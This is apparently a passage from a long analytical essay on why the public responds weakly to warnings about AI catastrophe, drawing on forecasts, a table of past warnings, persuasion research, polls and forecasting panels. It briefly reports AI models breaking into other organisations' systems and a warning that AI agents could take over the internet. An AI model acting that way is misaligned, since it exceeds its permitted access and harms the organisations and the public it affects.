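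Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does. Jones listed copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested a version of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about readers, but it does not settle whether journalists and legislators, whose time is limited, neglect one subject for the other.

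The most damaging charge against the people giving the warnings, and the one they have done least to answer, is that their numbers have no sound basis. Hubinger gave a personal estimate and showed no calculation. When the BBC put his figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, explained the difficulty in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the physics of orbits. For extinction by AI, there are no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate the chance. That leaves personal judgment, and in their view,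 stating it as a precise number only hides that it is judgment.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, Ball objected more to the people supplying the numbers than to the numbers themselves. He thought the press had assumed that people who make a technology must know best, and had let the AI industry set the terms of debate. He is partly right about their expertise. Coxon and Hubinger are well placed to judge what present models can do and how fast they are improving, but they have no special training in how hospitals, armies and governments would cope with a hostile AI. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction depends on both kinds of judgment.

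### Which past warnings were false alarms

Jones's claim that nothing has come to pass is easier to judge alongside the dates of the warnings. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the less famous warnings, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked about five years ahead and expected criminals to use AI to imitate voices and automate fraudulent messages.

| Warning | Due | Result |
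|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: something "seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, ten at most | 2019, at latest 2024 | Failed |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | 2021, at latest 2026 | Failed on the five-year date |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: voice imitation and automated fraud | About 2023 | Came true |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | No date | Little sign of misuse |
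| Amodei, 2023: without safeguards, AI could help many more people attempt biological attacks in two to three years | 2026 | Possibly prevented |
| Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2026: AI agents could become able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hubinger, 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | 2036 | Not yet due |

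Musk's warning counts as a false alarm because the latest date he gave passed without the event, although "seriously dangerous" is vague enough to argue over. Hinton's five-year forecast also counts as one. He had said that people should stop training radiologists, and following that advice would have done harm, because hospitals were still short of them years later. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and had only image analysis in mind.

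Critics most often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on any subject. It released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse, and many headlines reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. It then published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

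OpenAI's delay was a precaution against something that turned out not to matter much with that model. Its staff described the delay as an experiment in releasing models carefully, and outside researchers had to wait nine months. The warning was not a false alarm, because OpenAI said what people might do with the model and never said that they would, or when. It is also not a good example of a harm prevented, because two graduate students had built and published a model of about the same size by August, and no wave of fake news followed. But people respond to warnings as they remember them, and a reader who saw only the headlines would reasonably remember this one as a failed prediction.

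The warning about voice imitation proved accurate. In March 2019 criminals persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer about $243,000 by imitating his boss's voice by phone, apparently with AI software, according to the company's insurer. Such frauds have since become common. Warnings like this get little credit because people see the harm, once it arrives, as just another kind of crime.

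Amodei's warning about biological weapons is the hardest to judge. He told a Senate committee in July 2023 that the risk would be substantial without proper safeguards. Companies did add safeguards, and no such attack has happened. The safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have been great. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), but outsiders have to take the company's word for what it blocked.

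Eight well-known cases are not enough to calculate a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false, because that requires a full list that includes forgotten warnings. But the cases do show that Jones was wrong to say no warnings had come true. He was also too quick to dismiss loss of control, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. He was partly right about the gravest warnings, though, because most have no date or a distant one, so the people who give them cannot yet have earned a record of being right.

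### What makes a source believable

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied whether people discount a message when they distrust its source. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they did not. Both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

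Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) surveyed Americans for *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* and found that people trusted a source more if they thought it was not only knowledgeable but also honest and concerned about them. A source gained the most trust by defying its stereotype. Industry, which people expected to be callous, gained the most by showing concern.

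People also notice whose interests an argument serves. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read the views of a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued that the courts had too much power, but he was as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they needed more.

Agreement among sources helps persuade people if the sources reached it separately. *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (Harkins and Petty, 1987) found that three people giving three arguments persuaded students more than one person giving the same three. The advantage disappeared when students heard that the three people had worked together as a committee.

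None of these experiments concerned AI. If their results also apply to AI, a warning about it should be more persuasive from a university researcher than from a company executive, and more persuasive still from someone who gives up money to make it.

Such distrust is also reasonable, up to a point. How far a warning should move a listener depends on how much likelier the source is to give it when the danger is real:

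odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

A listener might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. If a disinterested scientist would give a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, the warning multiplies those odds by 8 and should raise the listener's estimate to about 30%. If a company that profits from alarm would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, its warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 and should raise the estimate only to about 7%. If the company would say the same thing whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 5%.

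These figures are invented, but finding out that a source is self-interested really can reduce the value of its warning to nothing. It doesn't give the listener a reason to think the danger is smaller than they thought before the warning. Samrat X and Sharma made the same point when they argued that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone. Trump's reasoning seems backwards. If the regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interest, which is usually a reason to listen.

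### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, answered the critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gave three arguments.

Alexander began with experts outside the big AI companies who are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began warning about it the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun,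 the third winner of that Turing Award, is not worried, and Alexander noted that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

An academic in Toronto or Montreal who gives these warnings gains little from Anthropic's valuation, so companies did not invent the fear to raise their share prices. Sacks could reply that Coxon's resignation was staged, but he would have to say the same of dozens of others.

A survey of experts does not show that the experts are right. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warned that the 2,778 researchers they surveyed in 2023 were experts in AI and not in forecasting. Between 38% and 51% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%. Those answers were fairly steady across different wordings, but answers about timing changed with the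 form of the question. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave answers that pointed to about 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied about 34. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every job, although a job is hardly more than a collection of tasks.

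Critics could also cite a less famous result from the same survey, in which 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers seem to think the risk is real and that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

Nor are 1,580 experts 1,580 independent witnesses. They read the same papers and go to the same conferences. If the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the views of *n* experts is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

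*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the opinions of 1,580 experts had a correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would provide about as much evidence as five independent opinions. Five informed people who independently feared extinction would still be worth listening to, but the size of the survey adds much less than it appears to.

People with a record of good forecasting have been far less alarmed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament that asked 88 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' and covers a single decade. But the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. In the same tournament they gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International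 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later found no clear link between accuracy on such short-term questions and views about extinction, so neither group has earned much deference on the long-term question.

Alexander's next argument was that AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he voiced concern about an arms race between companies. The idea itself is much older, since Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

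This is convincing evidence of sincerity, which Karpf grants anyway. But much of the force of an insider's warning comes from the thought that he has seen something the rest of us have not, and if Amodei was worried in 2013, his worry did not begin with anything he saw inside Anthropic. People who feared AI were also unusually likely to work on it, so a company full of worried researchers partly reflects who applied. The new part of his 2026 warning is the speed-up since the summer and the July attack, and listeners can judge those on the evidence without deciding whether to trust him.

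Finally, Alexander argued that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September mostly support him about the supposed plot to create hype, since no sensible publicity campaign would aim for such results. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because a slower build-out would mean less demand for chips and data centres. The president attacked the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development altogether.

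The argument is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. Companies in many industries have welcomed rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, and a modest law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs might suit the company very well. So none of the three arguments refutes Karpf's complaint. The complaint is a reason to scrutinize Amodei's remedies, but it is little evidence of whether the danger he describes is real.

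### Forecasters who build the hurricane

Weather forecasting is the usual model of a warning system that people have reason to trust, and AI differs from it in two ways.

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours for each active storm, compares them all with what happened and publishes the errors every year. The typical error a day ahead has fallen from 100 miles or more in the 1950s to roughly 30. With that many forecasts, anyone can check the forecasters' calibration. If a forecaster says "10%" a thousand times, the event should happen about 100 times, give or take 20. If the true rate were 5%, it would happen only about 50 times, and the error would be obvious. Hubinger has made one such forecast, so his calibration can't be checked this way. A safe decade would not show that he was wrong, because he thought that outcome most likely, and if the decade does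 not pass safely, nobody will be left to credit him.

Forecasters at the Hurricane Center also gain no customers from a stronger storm and could not stop it. Amodei sells the thing he warns about and could, at some cost, make less of it. People who hear him describe a danger while adding to it may conclude that he does not mean what he says. Coxon's explanation was that each company fears its rivals will go ahead regardless, which would make the behaviour consistent with real fear but not reassuring.

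An AI company that warns about its own models is like a chemical company that warns about its own plant. Each has a motive to distort the truth, but each also knows more than anyone outside. People usually worry that such companies will understate a hazard, as tobacco and asbestos manufacturers did for decades. A listener who ignores AI companies altogether misses what the only people who have worked with unreleased models can report.

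An obvious remedy is to let outsiders look, as Amodei proposes with embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees and report what they found. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law puts them there, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its own evaluators. He asked who would pay them, and predicted that poorly paid evaluators would end up applying to work for Anthropic, where he had seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. These are good arguments for giving evaluators public money and legal powers, but weaker arguments against having evaluators at all, since without them the public has only the companies' word.

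People who distrust the forecasts can still think AI is important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed whole economies. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent, and they expect its effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt new methods far more slowly than engineers invent them. They mainly advise governments to build resilience, so that society can absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted or prevented. Much of that work is useful whichever forecast is right. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is better off whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.38%.

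## The view that people believe the warnings but see nothing to do

On this view, much of the public accepts the warnings about AI but carries on as before because nobody has told them anything useful to do. People who judge AI by an ordinary chatbot, or distrust those who warn about it, have a reason to doubt the danger, but Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, does not seem to doubt it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and that he brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

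### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls provide good initial support for this view. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

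In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a widely quoted total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Two other September polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for the Economist taken on 18–21 September, days after Trump called the danger a hoax. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

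Because single polls can mislead, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI taken between March and October. He used only surveys with random samples and left out panels that anyone can join, because one such panel had found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3% agreed. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Pew asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio had been about two to one. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good".

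People outside the United States share this worry. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll in at least 15 countries, including Japan and Nigeria, in which loss of human control was among the most common fears.

These results are evidence against the idea that the public thinks AI is a toy, but they don't show how likely people think a disaster is. Someone may be "concerned" because they think a disaster is likely, or because they think it is very unlikely but too awful to ignore. People who say AI is moving "too fast" may not think it is dangerous, either. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March and found that 57% said AI was moving too fast, yet slightly more were optimistic about its future (44%) than pessimistic (41%). Questions about AI alone also can't show how much people worry about it compared with the price of groceries.

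### How AI ranks against other worries

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI as a priority, only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who listed AI make up about 5% of the remaining 73% of voters. Both shares are rough because of rounding, but thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to call it a priority.

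The midterm elections on 3 November showed much the same ranking. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving the rest divided among all other issues. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, found in a survey of 3,000 midterm voters that the cost of living motivated them most, and that healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that among the things that drove votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

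Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a top issue for them. This finding and his can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a voter can call ten issues important and still base their vote on only one.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credited anger over data centres with helping to shape key races. On balance, data centres probably changed some votes for Congress, but AI as such changed very few.

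People may believe the warnings and still rank AI low, because an issue can decide a vote only if the candidates seem to differ on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that until she saw action from anyone in Washington, her answer would be "You're all just sitting there." A voter who agrees with her might sensibly vote on healthcare, even if AI terrifies them.

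### Fear with and without a remedy

Psychologists' standard account of why frightened people might do nothing is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992).

When people hear a warning, they first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge how effective the recommended action would be. They deal with the danger if the action seems effective enough for the threat. Otherwise, they try to manage their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it.

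Someone who learns that radon gas is seeping into the basement, and that a fan will clear it, buys a fan. If the gas were in the air of the whole city and no fan could clear it, the same person might stop reading about it.

Witte's model makes the rival explanations harder to tell apart, because denial is one way of managing fear. A man who says AI is all hype may have concluded this from the evidence, or he may believe it because the alternative frightens him. He will give a pollster the same answer in both cases.

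Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this and other theories in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. This is a small effect. About 61% of the people who got the frightening message ended up above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the message had no effect. Messages that also told people what they could do, and that it would work, had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that did not.

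So adding efficacy roughly doubled the effect, as Witte would expect. She also predicted that fear without a remedy would backfire, but it still helped a little, and the meta-analysis found no circumstances in which it backfired. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) supported her theory more strongly. It included only the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

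Most of this research is about health, where the remedy is usually something a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. None of it is about AI. It gives some reason to expect that a warning about AI would work better if it included a remedy, and much less reason to think that frightening people without offering one makes them refuse to listen.

### A hurricane order and an AI warning

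A hurricane evacuation order might require everyone in a coastal zone to leave by six on Tuesday evening and go to the high school inland. It specifies an action, a place and a deadline, so a household can tell whether it has complied. Leaving also protects those who go even if their neighbours stay.

The remedies in Amodei's September essay, by contrast, are all for companies and governments to carry out, so an ordinary reader who believed all of it would not have learned of anything they could do themselves.

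There are things the plumber could do:

- agree on a family password, in case criminals imitate a relative's voice on the phone
- keep software updated, back up important files, and store some water and cash in case an attack shuts down the power or the banks
- save money or learn new skills in case AI threatens his work
- vote, write to his representatives, turn up at public hearings, or give money to a campaign

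The measures he can take at home are worthwhile protection against fraud, power cuts and unemployment, but they are useless against the extinction that Hubinger fears. Political action could help prevent extinction, but only if a great many people take it.

Suppose an hour spent writing to a senator has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether a law passes, and the law would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The writer's own risk of death falls by

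0.0000001 × 0.01 = one in a billion

If he values his life at $10 million, the hour he spends on the letter earns him one cent. If everyone else's life counts the same, the benefit to 340 million Americans is about $3.4 million. These figures are invented, but the benefit to one person really is far smaller than the benefit to everyone. By the cost-loss rule, a person who considers only his own safety should not write the letter, however firmly he believes the warning, so it would be unfair to say he is discounting it.

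If people fail to act because they see no remedy, they should act when offered one. Something like this happened on 3 November, when people voted on local ballot measures about data centres. A ballot measure, like an evacuation order, specifies an action, a place and a date. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests and approved five complete bans.

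The result is striking but offers only modest support for this view. The voters were already filling in a ballot, so voting on the measure took almost no extra effort. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised. And a town's ban may only move the data centre to the next county, which would do little to slow AI down.

### What people mean when they say they are concerned

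The voters may not have been thinking about dangerous AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults for an earlier poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. When opponents were offered three reasons, 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Fear of AI itself was not on the list, so the poll cannot show how many would have chosen it. Mills reports that people in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxieties about AI had affected how voters saw them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt the world was "less and less in their control" and were not angry about any single thing AI was doing.

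Much of the concern is about work. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A third is still a large share, but the finding that 73% fear for human survival does not mean that 73% agree with Coxon.

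Some people also believe in the harm but don't expect it to reach them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to cut job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both expectations can be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict losses, and nine in ten workers could correctly expect to keep their jobs. But people who think they are safe have little reason to look for a remedy, and offering them one might not change much.

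Comparing surveys also shows how much the wording of a question can change the answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, around the same time as Quinnipiac's. In the Annenberg survey, 30% gave a neutral answer about local data centres. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, reports a June survey that made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies.

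| What people were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% concerned |
| "A technology" causing the end of the human race (YouGov) | 41% concerned |
| Humanity going extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% think it likely |
| An outright ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% choose the ban |
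| An outright ban, or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 66% choose the standards |
| An AI data centre in their community (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 65% opposed |
| New data centres in their area, with a neutral answer (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% opposed |

AI is a technology, so anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also worry that some technology will. Yet the figure for the broader question was lower. Differences in the samples and dates may account for part of the gap, as may the phrase "could potentially", which covers almost any possibility. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion about extinction and formed one when asked.

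Agreeing with a poll question also requires nothing of respondents. In September 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". The question does mention a drawback, but few respondents would expect it to affect them personally. Roser's comparison still survives these objections fairly well, because wording changed how negative Americans were about AI but never made them positive. The polls are good evidence of unease, but they do little to show that most people have accepted a specific warning and given up.

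### Telling belief from polite agreement

None of these percentages measures efficacy. The claim that people see nothing to do rests on remarks like Theusch's and on low trust in the parties, so it is the least tested part of this view, though better evidence would not be hard to collect.

Pollsters could ask people what worries them before mentioning AI. They could read half the sample a statement that AI threatens human survival and the other half a statement that such talk is exaggerated. If large majorities of both halves agreed, many people would just be agreeing with whatever they heard. Asking the same people again three months later would show whether they had an opinion or had made one up on the spot. Pollsters could also ask about the chance of extinction from an asteroid or a pandemic, since someone who answers 30% for every hazard reveals little about their view of AI.

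Researchers could also test stated concern by giving each participant $20 and letting them donate any part of it to a group working on AI safety. If participants who say they are very concerned gave no more than those who say they are not, that would suggest the stated concern was not sincere, although some worried people might keep the money because they doubted the group could achieve anything.

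An experiment could test whether people believe a warning or only agree with it to be polite. Everyone would get the same warning, and a random half would also get one specific step to take, with a deadline and some evidence that it works. The step could be sending a comment by Friday to a regulator that must answer every submission. If people believe the warning and lack only a remedy, the added step should produce the most action among those who reported the most worry beforehand. If they were only being polite, those who reported the most worry should do no more than anyone else.

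## Does using everyday AI tools make people expect less from AI?

Expecting less from AI can mean expecting it to be less capable or expecting it to do less harm, and surveys often merge the two. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, Americans chose between calling AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" and calling it very different from earlier technology and a threat to people and society. They split evenly, at 49% each. Neither answer suited people who expected AI to outdo every living scientist and looked forward to it.

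Everyday use could raise people's expectations of what AI can do while lowering their expectations of how dangerous it is. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may have found it more useful than they expected, and it has probably done them no serious harm. Shumer complained that free tools hide how capable AI has become, but people who discover its abilities will not necessarily fear it more.

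His argument also assumes that people think of a chatbot when they hear about AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and another 6% named generative AI or language models. Robots and science fiction made up 8% of answers. The assumption therefore fits about a third of Americans, and the rest may be judging warnings by something else.

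### What the public expects AI to be able to do

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most useful figures on expected AI capability. They come from the eighth round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also asked members of the public the same questions.

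Respondents predicted when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. They also predicted how long a task the best model would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was an hour and a half.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
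|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | Nearly 8 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Just over 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 20 months |

The last column follows from the other two. If a group expects a record of *h* hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours *t* years later, then

doubling time = *t* / log₂(8/*h*)

For the public, that is 11 / log₂(8/3), or about 7.8 years.

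The public thus expected the record to double in about eight months and then to take 11 years to go from three hours to eight. Each median comes from a separate question, so any one respondent may not have held both views. But the pattern looks more like exponential growth bias than the effect of using a bad chatbot. People who thought AI was as weak as an old free tool should have given a low figure for 2026 too, unless they started from the current record and added a little.

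The public's median forecast for the end of the year was too low even before the survey closed. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the record can only rise. The experts may also have been too cautious about the longer term. If the record doubled every seven months, the pace Weeks cited for tasks at 50% success, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, before any of the three median dates.

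The institute also asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

Karpathy could explain the difference between the public and the experts by pointing out that most people had not used AI for the kinds of work at which it had improved most. But the public may simply have read less about AI than the experts. The published results do not compare heavy AI users among the public with people who never use it, so they cannot show whether use contributed to the difference.

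People who expect a lot from AI do not necessarily fear it. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The groups that expected the fastest progress were also the most optimistic about it. However, someone can expect AI to do good on balance and still think it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

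### A disputed question on the same panel

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, strongly criticized an earlier panel question that offered a choice between "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and calling so much progress "slow" may have raised everyone's expectations.

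The post also criticised the institute for asking what share of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030 and then reporting the answers as probabilities. If someone were asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, and they thought an eruption had a 51% chance, they should answer close to 100%, since the volcanologists will all know whether it happened. That answer predicts what the volcanologists will say, so it does not reveal the person's 51% estimate.

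A co-author of the report replied that panellists understood they were picking the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute nevertheless changed its wording in December 2025. The critics were right about the probabilities, but their objections don't apply to the time-horizon forecasts, which anyone can check against a published number. The impact ratings are more open to doubt, because people may still disagree in 2040 about what an 8 means.

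### How a silly mistake lowers expectations

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) provides more direct evidence about what people learn from watching a chatbot. In an experiment that rewarded accurate predictions of where AI would succeed, people relied strongly on how hard each task seemed for a human. They also treated AI's success or failure at one task as evidence of a general ability that determined how well it would do on the others.

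Someone who judges AI this way after seeing a silly mistake, like the car wash one, will expect too little of it on difficult work, as the experience explanation predicts.

The same habit can also make people expect too much. Someone who hears that an AI has solved a famous mathematical problem may assume it can be trusted with a train timetable. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public mostly hears about AI's best performances and so overestimates how reliable it is. Both errors are plausible, and the same person could make both at different times. How people's expectations change depends on which results they see, so the time they spend with a chatbot is a poor predictor of that change.

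### Why national totals cannot show what use does

The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, yet only 16% expected AI to benefit society, according to Pew findings reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey in which 65% of US adults said they had used a language model in the past week and 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people. These figures do not show whether using AI reassures people, because they do not compare users with non-users.

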